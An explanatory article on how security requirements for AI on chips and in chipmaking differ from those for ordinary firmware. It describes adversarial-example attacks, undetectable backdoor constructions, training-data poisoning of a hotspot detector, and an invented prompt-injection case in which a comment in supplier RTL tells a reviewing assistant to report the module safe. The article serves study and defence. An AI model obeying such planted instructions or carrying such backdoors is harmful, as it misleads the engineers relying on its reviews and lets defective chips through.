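# How security requirements for AI differ from those for ordinary software on chips and in chipmaking

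## Chips, ordinary software and trained models: what is being compared

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit, and most chips that compute also run software. For decades, programmers wrote that software as instructions for what a device should do with each input, and security engineers tried to keep outsiders from stealing, altering or faking the instructions and the data. Many chips now run trained models as well, whose behaviour comes from examples rather than written rules. Chip companies also use trained models to design circuits, test them and inspect the finished parts. In both cases, engineers have to decide what they must protect and from whom, and the obvious starting point is the list they already have for ordinary software.

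### One camera, two kinds of software

An invented but realistic example is a camera over a conveyor belt in a factory that packages chips. It photographs each chip that passes and flags those with cracked cases or bent pins. *Rethinking Security for Edge AI*, by Bos and Sawyer, lists network cameras among the products that now contain neural processors. (Both work for NXP, which makes chips, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.) The camera's main chip holds an ordinary processor and an AI accelerator, a block of circuitry for a model's arithmetic. A flash memory chip next to it keeps its contents when the power is off.

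Most of what the camera does is controlled by firmware, the software that ships inside a device, starts it up and runs its parts. Firmware is deterministic, meaning that written rules fix the correct output for each input. One rule might be that if the average brightness of a picture falls below 40, the camera doubles the exposure time. If the camera halves it instead, that is a bug, and a programmer can find the line responsible. Bugs are common. *Hardware Security Failure Scenarios* (Mell and Bojanova, 2024), a report from the US standards institute NIST, cites a figure of up to 25 per 1,000 lines of delivered software. But anyone who has the rule can tell whether a given behaviour is a bug.

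The crack detector is a neural network. It takes in a photograph as a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by weights w₁, w₂, …, adds up the results and one more learned number, b, and applies a simple function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Thousands of these units, arranged in successive layers, turn the photograph into a single score, such as 0.91, and the firmware treats any score above 0.5 as a crack.

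The weights came from training rather than being written by hand. Engineers gave the network thousands of photographs with the right answers, and a program measured the error, L, in the network's answers. The program then replaced each weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, a small step (η sets its size) in the direction that reduces L, and repeated this many times. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the camera uses them to score new photographs, which is called inference. Training and inference usually happen in different places. In the kind of system that *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews, developers train the model elsewhere, possibly on a large server, and compress it before putting it on the device.

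Quantization, a common way to compress a model, stores each weight in fewer bits. A network with a million weights takes up 4 megabytes at 32 bits per weight and 1 megabyte at 8 bits. The weights have to be rounded, because eight bits allow only 256 different values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, for example, a weight of 0.4217 is rounded to the nearest available level, 0.4196. Most chips' scores barely change, but a few scores near the 0.5 threshold may cross it.

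We can only measure the detector's accuracy by counting its errors. Suppose (the figures are made up) that the network inspects 10,000 chips, 200 of them cracked, and that it misses 6 of the cracked chips and wrongly flags 98 of the others. Its miss rate is 3% and its false-alarm rate is 1%. If the factory's specification allows these rates, the network meets it, even though it got 104 chips wrong. A missed crack is not in itself a bug, and no particular line of code causes it. The detector is a probabilistic AI application because its correctness is an error rate over many inputs, which is also why nobody can verify it the way they would verify a program. Given the same photograph and the same weights, it normally produces the same score every time, so "probabilistic" does not mean that its output is random.

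A trained network is stored like any other data, so anything that protects files can also protect its weights. Vakulenko (2020), in *Using PSA Security Toolbox to protect ML on the edge*, explains that the weights are commonly stored as a block of data inside the firmware on the smallest devices and as a file on larger ones.

### Chips that run AI, and AI that helps make chips

The camera is an example of a chip that runs AI. Because it inspects chips, it also belongs to the other setting, AI that helps design, inspect and manufacture chips. If a rival copies the weights, the camera's maker loses an investment, but if someone has made the network overlook a particular flaw, the factory ships bad chips to its customers.

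Trained models are also used much earlier in a chip's life. Engineers describe a digital circuit in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to check that code and turn it into gates. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of large language models for writing RTL, test programs and security checks. It also reports a trial of an automated workflow on an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has made public. The workflow identified the assets of one module, the entry point for configuration requests, then wrote a threat model and a set of tests. In simulation the module accepted all 31 test requests, and 30 of them reached the accelerator's internal units without any check that the sender was authorized to make them. The other went to an unused address. Hasan and colleagues do not call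 this a hole in any product, since the surrounding chip may well filter requests before they reach the module. A language model proposed the tests, but the results came from a simulator, which is deterministic software.

A model that helps design chips itself needs protection. Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Becomes Much Bigger Issue For AI/ML Chips, Tools* lists threats that include an attacker working out a chip's architecture from a design model's outputs, or extracting the model and using it to copy the chip or build weaknesses into it.

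Mistakes in a chip's design matter more than mistakes in firmware because they are harder to undo. The camera's maker can send out new firmware overnight but can't fix a flaw in the silicon that way. Mell and Bojanova worked from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of 938 types of security weakness. Of these, 108 concern hardware design, and most of those have no counterpart in software. Known cases of hardware vulnerabilities are rare, or at least rarely published. The companion list of actual vulnerabilities grows by more than 25,000 entries a year, but by February 2024 it had only 131 for hardware.

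### What a security requirement is

A security requirement names an asset worth protecting, an attacker who might go after it, and a property the asset must keep despite that attacker. For example, a thief who takes a camera home and owns a soldering iron must not be able to read the weights of the AI model stored in it. If the requirement didn't specify the attacker, it would be hard to test, because no device withstands every attacker. *Five steps to successful threat modelling*, a guide from the British processor designer Arm, starts similarly, with how people will use the device, who deals with it and which assets it holds.

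Arm's *Platform Threat Model and Security Goals* (2020) describes two useful types of attacker. Software attackers reach the device over a network, although they may first have taken a few copies apart at home. Simple hardware attackers have physical access to the device and cheap equipment such as a soldering iron and an oscilloscope. Arm includes repair shops, resellers and thieves in this group. Arm also separates finding a weakness from exploiting it, which matters for the camera. Vakulenko points out that physical attacks are still too cumbersome to carry out on many devices at once, but that a secret from one device, such as a decrypted model or the key to it, can enable a software attack on millions.

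NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information. InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004*, a page of extracts from the same standard, defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as a disruption of access to information or its use. The standard counts authenticity as part of integrity. Chip engineers often list it separately, in the sense given by NIST's glossary entry *authenticity*, which is that data came from its purported source. The distinction matters for updates because a firmware file can arrive unaltered and still come from an impostor.

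### The classic chip defence, step by step

Chipmakers have settled on a chain of checks as their defence. The first link, which nothing else checks, is called the root of trust. One definition in NIST's glossary entry for *roots of trust* is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." In the camera, it is a small area of the main chip that holds a few keys and some startup code in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. PSA Certified's *Platform Security Model* (2023), the basis of a certification scheme for connected devices, calls for as few trusted services as possible so that engineers can analyse them properly.

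Secure boot comes next. When the camera powers on, the processor first runs the code in read-only memory. That code loads the next piece of software from flash and, before running it, computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The maker has already computed the same fingerprint and signed it with a private key, producing a signature that nobody without that key can forge. The camera holds the matching public key and uses it to check whether the signature fits the fingerprint. If it fits, the software runs and checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If it does not, startup ends in a safe state that the maker chose in advance.

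Under this scheme, the camera would still accept last year's firmware with a publicly known vulnerability, because the signature remains valid. So the camera must also compare version numbers and reject the older version, except in an authorised recovery. Engineers call this anti-rollback.

If the network's weights sit inside the firmware image, as Vakulenko explains, the firmware's signature covers them as well. If another company supplies the network and updates it on its own schedule, the camera also needs that company's public key. In both cases the signature shows who signed the weights and that nobody has changed them since, but not how well they find cracks.

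Secure boot would be of little use if a debug port were left open. Engineers use these ports to stop the processor and inspect its memory. The ports have to be open on the assembly line so that engineers can find faults. In Arm's threat model, the manufacturer disables them or puts them behind access control when the device receives its keys. A camera returned for repair may need its port reopened, and whoever requests this must prove their identity. Vakulenko notes that a port anyone can use gives an attacker full access to memory at any point in the device's operation, including when the weights are there unencrypted.

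Encrypted storage protects against a thief who bypasses the main chip and reads the flash chip next to it. The camera encrypts what it stores using a hardware unique key, which PSA Certified (2022) defines as a secret that differs from device to device and never leaves the root of trust. Anyone who copies the flash chip gets scrambled data, and a second camera can't decrypt it because it has a different key. For a model, somebody at the factory has to put the decryption key for the weights into the device, and Vakulenko considers it a substantial risk that the key leaks there. He prefers chips that arrive with provisioning keys already inside, so that the model's key can be delivered in encrypted form, even after the camera has left the factory.

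The last step, attestation, allows a device to be checked remotely. A server in the factory can use it to check that the device on the line is a real camera running the right software. Arm's *PSA Certified Attestation API 2.0* (2026) describes the exchange. The server sends a challenge, a fresh value of 32, 48 or 64 bytes. The root of trust creates a report containing the device's identity, its security state and the hash of each component it has loaded, adds the challenge, and signs the report with a key that only the attestation service can use. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of known good ones. Because the challenge is new each time, an old report will not pass. If the report includes a hash of the weights, the server can also identify which version of the network is running.

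### Four threats from below

All these steps protect the bits in memory from attackers who come in through software, ports or storage. Hardware engineers also worry about four well-known threats that bypass the checks or operate at a level below them.

A side channel is a physical or timing signal, such as power draw or radio emission, that reveals what a chip computes. An attacker who reads it changes nothing, so a signature check cannot detect the attack. Fault injection is deliberately causing a chip to make an error. For example, a brief dip in supply voltage can make the processor skip an instruction, which may be the one that checks the signature.

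A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture. A counterfeit chip is a relabelled used part, a reject or an unauthorised copy that its seller passes off as something else.

The root of trust helps least against Trojans and counterfeits, because it is part of the chip and everything above it relies on the chip being genuine. Arm's threat model excludes supply-chain attacks and leaves physical side channels and fault injection to each product's risk assessment.

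### The same camera with and without a network

PSA Certified's *Smart Camera SESIP Profile* (2022) is a template for evaluating the security of network cameras, and it allows for cameras with a neural network. It lists each asset and the properties to preserve. The first six rows of the table and the row for weights follow the profile, except that Vakulenko adds authenticity for weights. The last two rows draw on Hasan and colleagues, who count the data passing through an accelerator and the datasets used to develop the model as assets. The properties in those two rows are inferred from the leaks and manipulation they warn about.

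| Asset | Camera without AI | Camera with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | integrity, authenticity, confidentiality | the same |
| Certificate for checking firmware | integrity, authenticity | the same |
| Video stream | integrity, confidentiality | the same, and it is now the network's input |
| Passwords and keys | integrity, confidentiality | the same |
| Settings | integrity | the same, and they now include the 0.5 threshold |
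| Camera ID and event logs | integrity | the same |
| Weights and structure of the network | none | integrity, authenticity, confidentiality |
| Intermediate results inside the accelerator | none | integrity, confidentiality |
| Training photographs (kept outside the camera) | none | integrity, confidentiality |

The profile does not include availability among its properties. It covers availability indirectly, by listing computing power, network bandwidth and storage space as things an attacker may want for their own sake, for instance to mine cryptocurrency.

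The assets in the left-hand column still need protection after a neural network is added. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives a practical reason for securing them first, which is that an attacker can change a model's output by breaking into the ordinary software around it instead of crafting a picture to fool it. Someone who controls the camera's firmware doesn't need to trick the crack detector, because they can make the firmware report "no crack" whatever the score.

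In the new rows, the profile treats the model as one more piece of data to keep secret and unaltered, using the encrypted storage and isolation that already protect the keys. These measures are sensible, but they don't ensure that the model works correctly. Even if the weights are genuine, unaltered and secret, a certain pattern of glare on the chip's case could make the network miss the crack. The camera would then have failed at its job even though every property in the table held. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on models that run on devices and found that about a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, which include inputs made to mislead a model. None of the defence papers dealt with such attacks, while half were about theft of the model. Paper counts are a poor measure of danger, but these suggest that researchers have made more progress on the part of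 the problem that resembles ordinary file protection.

Engineers disagree about how special AI chips are, and the table could support either side. The camera's maker still has to go through each requirement on the old list, decide whether to keep or change it, and add any new ones.

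## Theory: what can be guaranteed for a program and for a model

A requirement is only useful if somebody can show that a product meets it. An engineer can prove that the camera's firmware follows the exposure rule for every possible picture, but can only measure how often the crack detector is wrong. People usually explain this difference by calling AI "probabilistic", a word they use for two different things, and fixing one does not fix the other.

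### Random answers and error rates

Sometimes "probabilistic" means that the output is random. A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A small program called the sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. An engineer can turn off this randomness by setting the sampler's "temperature" to zero. The sampler then always takes the most probable token, and the same question ought to produce the same answer every time.

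A language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

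The underlying cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, it computes (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server answers several users' requests together in a batch, and its graphics processors (GPUs, the accelerators that run most large models) divide up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The number of other people using the server can therefore change the last digits of a token's score. This rarely matters, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it determines which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers to 350 requests with and without batching in *LLM-42*. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon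 after the first difference they had almost nothing in common.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how this affects test results. They ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a competition mathematics test with only 30 problems, but varied by about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. The variation almost disappeared when they used 32-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit.

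Yuan and colleagues blame the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a GPU finish their work. Thinking Machines disputes this for language models, because the same matrix multiplication gave identical bits in 1,000 runs on one GPU. For some other networks the finishing order does matter, and an attacker can influence it. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) ran a second program on the same GPU as a simple classifier. By tuning that program's workload, they got the classifier to give the answer they wanted at least 82.7% of the time without changing its input. (The lead author works for Groq, which sells chips that compete with GPUs.) The attack worked only on inputs within a few billionths of the boundary between two answers, so it poses little threat in high-precision arithmetic, although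 the margin grows at lower precision.

Engineers can remove this kind of randomness if they accept a slower system. Thinking Machines rewrote the GPU routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown in a widely used server program, where one request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of all 11 requests in the batch by 56%. Their own design checks only the answers that have to be repeatable.

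Repeatability is useful for security because an auditor with the same hardware and software can rerun a request and check for exact equality, which would expose a provider that had quietly swapped the model (*DiFR*, 2025). But a setting labelled "deterministic" is weak evidence of repeatability. In *Vosti* (2026), Qin, Du and colleagues tested such settings in two popular server programs. With one of the two models they tried, every configuration produced mismatches in every kind of test. They then built a server with a machine-checked proof that the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler give the same scores, down to the last bit, whatever else the server is doing. As they note, this doesn't make the scores correct, and a model that always gave the same wrong answer would still satisfy the proof.

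The crack detector is "probabilistic" in the other sense of the word. If the camera does its arithmetic in whole numbers, as many small chips do after quantization, the additions are exact and their order makes no difference. The detector then misses the same 6 of the 200 cracked chips on every run, and more careful rounding would not change its 3% miss rate. Conversely, a program that generates encryption keys must produce random output, but it is still ordinary software with a written specification.

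### Proof and testing

In the exposure rule, average brightness is a whole number from 0 to 255, so an engineer can check all 256 cases. Most programs have too many inputs to check one by one, so a proof has to cover them all at once. Qin and colleagues used induction, showing that a property holds when the server starts and that every step preserves it, so it holds forever. The proof still depends on assumptions, such as that the compiler correctly translates their code into GPU instructions.

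A proof also needs a precise statement of what "correct" means, and nobody has one for cracks. An engineer who could define a crack in terms of pixels could write that definition into the firmware and wouldn't need a network. The network can therefore only be tested on samples, and simple arithmetic limits what testing can establish.

Suppose the detector misses a fraction p of all cracked chips. The probability that it catches n randomly chosen cracked chips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it catches them all, an engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this probability is below 5%. The borderline case is (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the borderline is p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting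 operations without a single complication.

A detector that caught all 200 cracked chips in the factory's test could therefore still have a miss rate of 1.5%. To show that the detector misses at most one cracked chip in a million, the factory would have to test it on about three million cracked chips without a miss. If 2% of chips are cracked, as in that test, the factory would have to photograph about 150 million chips to find that many.

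The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical programs need. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. According to a page on formal methods from NASA, where both men worked, engineers must use mathematical proof for such systems. So programs and trained models are equally hard to test. The difference is that programmers can use proof when testing isn't enough.

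### When an attacker chooses the input

The rule of three assumes that the test photographs are drawn at random from the same distribution as the images the camera will capture in use. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the input. Testing estimates how often errors occur among typical inputs, but an attacker needs only one input that causes an error and can then reuse it. A detector that fails on one photograph in a million fails every time if someone keeps showing it that photograph.

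This would matter less if such inputs were hard to find, but for neural networks they are easy. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-line recipe called the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the photograph as a list of numbers, and L is the error that training adjusts the weights to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how L changes as each pixel gets brighter. The formula leaves the weights fixed and uses only the sign of each entry, changing every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases L.

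A very simple crack detector with invented numbers shows why it works. Its single unit multiplies a million pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), by weights with an average size of 0.001, adds the results to get a sum s, and reports the score 1/(1 + e^−s). For a cracked chip s is 2.3, so the score is 0.91. Changing each pixel by 0.004 is about one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels, far too little to see. If every change lowers the sum, s falls by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.004 = 4. The score drops to about 0.15, and the firmware reports no crack.

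If the same tiny changes had gone up or down at random, they would mostly have cancelled out. They would have moved s by about 0.004, a thousandth as much, and the score would still be 0.91. A tester could add random noise to photographs for years without hitting on the picture that the formula produces in one step.

Real networks have many layers, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like this simple sum for the attack to work. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the brightness range, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

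To use the formula, an attacker needs the weights or a good copy of them, which is one reason to keep the weights secret. The attacker also needs control over individual pixels. Someone who can only scratch or mark the chip under the lens has a harder job, because lighting and focus obscure small changes.

### Certified robustness

A real guarantee against an attacker is possible, within limits. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of the photograph, add random noise to every pixel of each copy and run the network on all of them. They then use the most common answer instead of the network's answer for the original photograph. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

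Say the network answers "crack" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half. If an attacker shifts the original photograph slightly, the new noisy copies overlap heavily with the old ones, so the share can't fall by much. Cohen and colleagues proved that "crack" remains the most common answer for any change smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. They measure the size of a change by squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is about 1.16. Nobody can compute p exactly, so it has to come from sampling, and the certificate carries a small chance of being wrong (0.1% in their experiments). Here sampling is legitimate even against an attacker, because the defender draws the noise after the attacker has settled on a picture.

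The radius covers only small changes. The invented attack above changed a million pixels by 0.004 each, which gives a size of 4, well outside the radius of 1.16. A larger σ would extend the radius, but noise of 0.5 is already half the distance between black and white, and a hairline crack would probably disappear in it. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the method could certify a correct answer for 49% of the test images against changes smaller than 0.5. The certificate also doesn't show that the original answer was right. Its measure of change suits the mathematics better than the factory, because a patch of glare that moves slightly across the chip's case counts as a huge change, even though such movement is ordinary on the line.

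### Backdoors that no test can find

A camera maker that buys its network from a supplier has to consider the supplier as a possible attacker, as well as outsiders. The supplier may have built in a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the buyer may have no practical way to detect such a backdoor.

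The simpler construction uses a digital signature, the same tool that secure boot relies on. The supplier takes a good network and adds a part that reads some of the input's bits, for example the lowest bit of each pixel, as a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives whatever answer the supplier wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Only the supplier holds the private key, so nobody else can produce an input that sets off the backdoor. By the theorem, a buyer who can only feed inputs to the network and look at the answers can't find a single input on which it differs from the clean version, unless the buyer has an unrealistic amount of computing power or can forge signatures. Random testing won't find one in practice, because at a common security level a valid signature would turn up by chance about once in 10³⁸ tries.

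A buyer who inspected that network might notice the signature checker. The paper's other construction removes this clue for particular types of simple network. The supplier uses the agreed training data and procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. No efficient test can tell the result from an honestly trained network, even given all the weights and the training data. This proof needs a stronger assumption, that a certain noisy geometric problem (related to the lattice problems behind some modern encryption) is hard to solve.

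These proofs show that such backdoors can exist, but they aren't evidence that anyone has sold one, and the version that withstands inspection doesn't cover the deep networks in most products. Researchers have built cruder backdoors by poisoning the training data of chip-design models or by splitting the hidden behaviour between model and chip. Still, the theorem means that nobody can promise to meet this requirement for every network: "The buyer shall test the model and confirm that it contains no backdoor." The classic chain of checks doesn't help either, because the supplier's signature on the weights is genuine.

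The buyer can avoid the problem by training the network in-house with its own random numbers, or by using smoothing. The proof by Cohen and colleagues holds for any network, including one with a backdoor. If the trigger changes the picture by less than R, it can't alter the majority answer, so the buyer doesn't need to find the backdoor.

### Patching and retraining

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that ordinary cyberattacks exploit correctable mistakes by programmers or users, whereas attacks on AI exploit inherent limits of the algorithms that "currently cannot be fixed."

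When the simple detector scores a cracked chip at 0.15, the firmware has carried out every multiplication as written, so there is no faulty line to correct. Whether the weakness can be fixed depends on what counts as a fix. If the camera halves the exposure time when it should double it, a programmer can remove that bug for every input by changing one line, and the rest of the firmware stays as it was. The nearest equivalent for the network is to add the misread photographs, correctly labelled, to the training data and retrain. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on altered images in this way, the error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, so an attacker would still succeed about once in six tries. Retraining can also shift every weight, so the new network may miss cracks that the old one caught. The factory therefore has to measure its error rates again, while a programmer who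 fixes one line can often retest only the code around it.

The claim is too strong in other respects. The attack is mathematically impossible inside a certified radius, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. AI is also not the only technology with flaws that nobody can patch, because flaws in silicon are permanent too. A model is harder to repair than a program but much easier to replace than a chip, since the camera's maker can install a new network with an update.

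The Belfer Center also concedes that ordinary defences help, since many attackers first have to steal the weights or break into the training data. Its more useful observation is that reporting flaws and shipping patches helps much less against adversarial examples than against ordinary software flaws, which are usually secret and easy to fix once reported. The flaw behind adversarial examples is already widely known, and nobody has a complete remedy for it.

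### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Language models have a weakness of their own that superficially resembles SQL injection. SQL injection is possible when a website builds a command for its database by pasting in text that a visitor typed. If that text contains a further command, the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

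Prompt injection looks similar. In an invented example from chip design, an engineer asks an assistant built on a language model to review RTL code from an outside supplier and report any security problems. The code includes a comment that contains an instruction to report that the module is safe. The comment has no effect on the circuit, but the model may follow the instruction.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database handles commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, and nothing in it separates the engineer's instruction from the supplier's comment. Developers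 can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark the untrusted text, and both make an attack less likely to succeed. Filtering out known phrases works poorly because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

He proposes a different comparison, with a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that some attacks will get through. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate successful attacks.

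David C's argument is based on how current models work and isn't a theorem. He says only that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has. His argument is still more convincing than the Belfer Center's general claim, because it identifies exactly what made the fix for SQL injection work and shows that models lack it. Making the model deterministic wouldn't supply it, because at temperature zero and with perfect rounding, a comment that fooled the assistant once would do so every time.

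### AI as software

Others find this emphasis on what is new unhelpful. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post for CISA, Lai and Spring argue that AI is a type of software and that its developers have been skipping ordinary precautions. They want AI flaws to get the same public identification numbers as other vulnerabilities, and they want models and their training data listed in software bills of materials, the parts lists that let customers check what a product contains. They also say that programs that load model files should guard against code hidden inside them, which is a very old kind of attack.

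Lai and Spring accept that adversarial inputs differ in practice from the malformed inputs that programmers already screen out. They disagree with the Belfer Center mostly about what to do first, and would leave the AI-specific problems until the rest of the system is secure. This seems right for the crack detector, because badly protected firmware is the easier target. It is less convincing for the assistant that reviews RTL code. The assistant's job includes reading the supplier's files, so the supplier doesn't have to break into anything to attack the assistant.

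### Deterministic checks around a model

David C and Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) arrive at much the same design. If nobody can guarantee what the model will output, ordinary software outside the model should limit what the output can do. Microsoft, which sells security products, calls this software a mediator. The model proposes an action, and the mediator compares it with a fixed list of permitted actions, checks the details, limits how often the action can happen, and only then releases the password or key needed to do it. Because the mediator follows written rules, engineers can specify it, test it and perhaps prove it correct.

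David C passes on a principle from an online discussion for choosing the rules. While a model is processing material from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a supplier's code could then write comments for the engineer but couldn't approve the module or open the company's other designs. He also points to a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, which takes the idea further. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A separate model reads the untrusted text and can only return data, such as a name or a date. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and checks each step against the rules. The untrusted text can't add steps to the program, though it can still supply a false name.

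In chip design, deterministic tools can sometimes check a model's work as well as limit what the model can do. If a language model rewrites a circuit to make it smaller, a program called an equivalence checker can try to prove that the old and new versions behave identically. If the proof succeeds, it holds regardless of how the model produced the new version or whether someone had tampered with the model. This method requires a trustworthy original to compare against, which an engineer doesn't have when asking for a new circuit from a description in English.

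Microsoft acknowledges that mediation doesn't make every permitted action safe, and that dangerous or irreversible actions need separate approval. Mediation is of limited use for the crack detector because it has only two outputs, "crack" and "no crack", and the factory has to permit both. A mediator could stop the line if the share of rejected chips suddenly changed, but it wouldn't catch a single false "no crack". To catch that, the factory needs another check on the chip, such as an electrical test or an X-ray.

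## Experiments: poisoned training data in chip design and inspection

Data poisoning requires far less access than the suppliers had in the backdoor proofs, where they controlled all of training. An attacker adds some examples to data that someone else will train on, and an honest engineer using an ordinary training program then builds the backdoor without knowing it.

Programmers can find and undo a malicious change to ordinary code because they keep every version of a program. A tool can compare today's firmware with last month's and list the lines that differ. If someone has changed the 40 in the camera's exposure rule to a 4, the list shows the change and usually the account that made it. The programmer then restores the old line.

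In training, each photograph moves many of the network's weights by a tiny amount, and thousands of other photographs move the same weights, so a poisoned photograph doesn't correspond to anything like a line of code. Comparing the old crack detector with the new one doesn't reveal the poison, because retraining shifts nearly every weight even with clean data. Deleting the bad photograph from the archive doesn't change a network that has already learned from it. The factory has to work out which photographs were bad and then retrain without them. Comparing two versions of the archive shows which photographs are new, but all of them, including the poisoned ones, may be real pictures with the right labels.

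### Hiding a bad layout

In *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD*, Liu, Tan and colleagues tested this kind of attack in 2020 on a network that looks for lithographic hotspots. These are places where a chip layout obeys every written design rule but still risks printing with two wires touching or one wire broken. A chip factory prints a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive layer on the silicon. The shapes are so small that the light bends around them, and each shape affects how its neighbours print. Designers want to find hotspots while they can still change the layout.

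The traditional method is to simulate the printing, which is slow. Designers can also search the layout for known bad patterns, which is quick but misses new ones. A neural network trained on simulated examples is much faster than the simulator and can recognise patterns that nobody has listed.

The attacker in this experiment is a layout designer inside a chip company who wants defects to reach production. The designer doesn't train the network and can't choose its structure, but the company uses the designer's layouts as training data. Every layout must obey the design rules and carry the label that the simulator gives it, so the attacker can't mislabel any.

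The network examined square pieces of layout, called clips, each 1,110 nanometres wide, and decided whether the central 195 nanometres contained a hotspot. Its training set held 72,363 harmless clips and 104,855 with hotspots. Trained on clean data, it recognised 95% of the hotspots and 82% of the harmless clips in a separate test set.

Liu and colleagues then added 7,586 harmless clips that all had the same small extra piece of metal in the same position. These equaled about 4.3% of the clean set. The metal's shape was common in the same layouts, and it touched nothing, so the circuit worked as before. The simulator confirmed that the clips were still harmless. The retrained network performed as well as before on ordinary clips, but it classified real hotspots containing the extra metal as harmless 97% of the time.

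This follows from the training rule. Every training clip that contained the metal shape was harmless, so any step that made the network associate the shape with "harmless" reduced the error L, and no example had the opposite effect. The network still learned what real hotspots look like, but it also learned a shortcut that overrode this knowledge whenever the shape was present.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020) repeated the attack on a deeper network in a longer study, *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD*. The network missed every hotspot with the trigger. A single network could also learn two different triggers at once. Three other types of network that chip researchers had proposed for hotspot detection were vulnerable too.

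Rerunning the simulator on the training clips to check their labels doesn't reveal the poisoning, because the labels are correct. Plotting the training clips didn't separate the poisoned ones from the rest either. Inside the backdoored network, clips with the trigger produced visibly different patterns of activity from other clips, but Liu and colleagues left open whether a defender could use this difference.

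### Breaking the shortcut

The proposed defence requires the company to know which team supplied each layout clip. Suppose three teams contribute layouts and one has a malicious member. The company trains a separate network on each team's clips and uses the majority classification. In the experiments, this cut the attack's success rate from about 100% to between 7% and 15%, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary clips.

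The attack still succeeds about as often as simple arithmetic would predict. The poisoned network nearly always votes "harmless" when the trigger is present, so a hotspot passes the majority vote if either of the two clean networks also misses it. Each clean network misses roughly 5% of hotspots. If their mistakes were independent, at least one would miss a given hotspot with probability 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. With five teams and one attacker, at least two of the four clean networks would have to miss the same hotspot, which would happen about 1.4% of the time under the same assumption. In practice the networks probably tend to miss the same clips, so the real figure would be higher.

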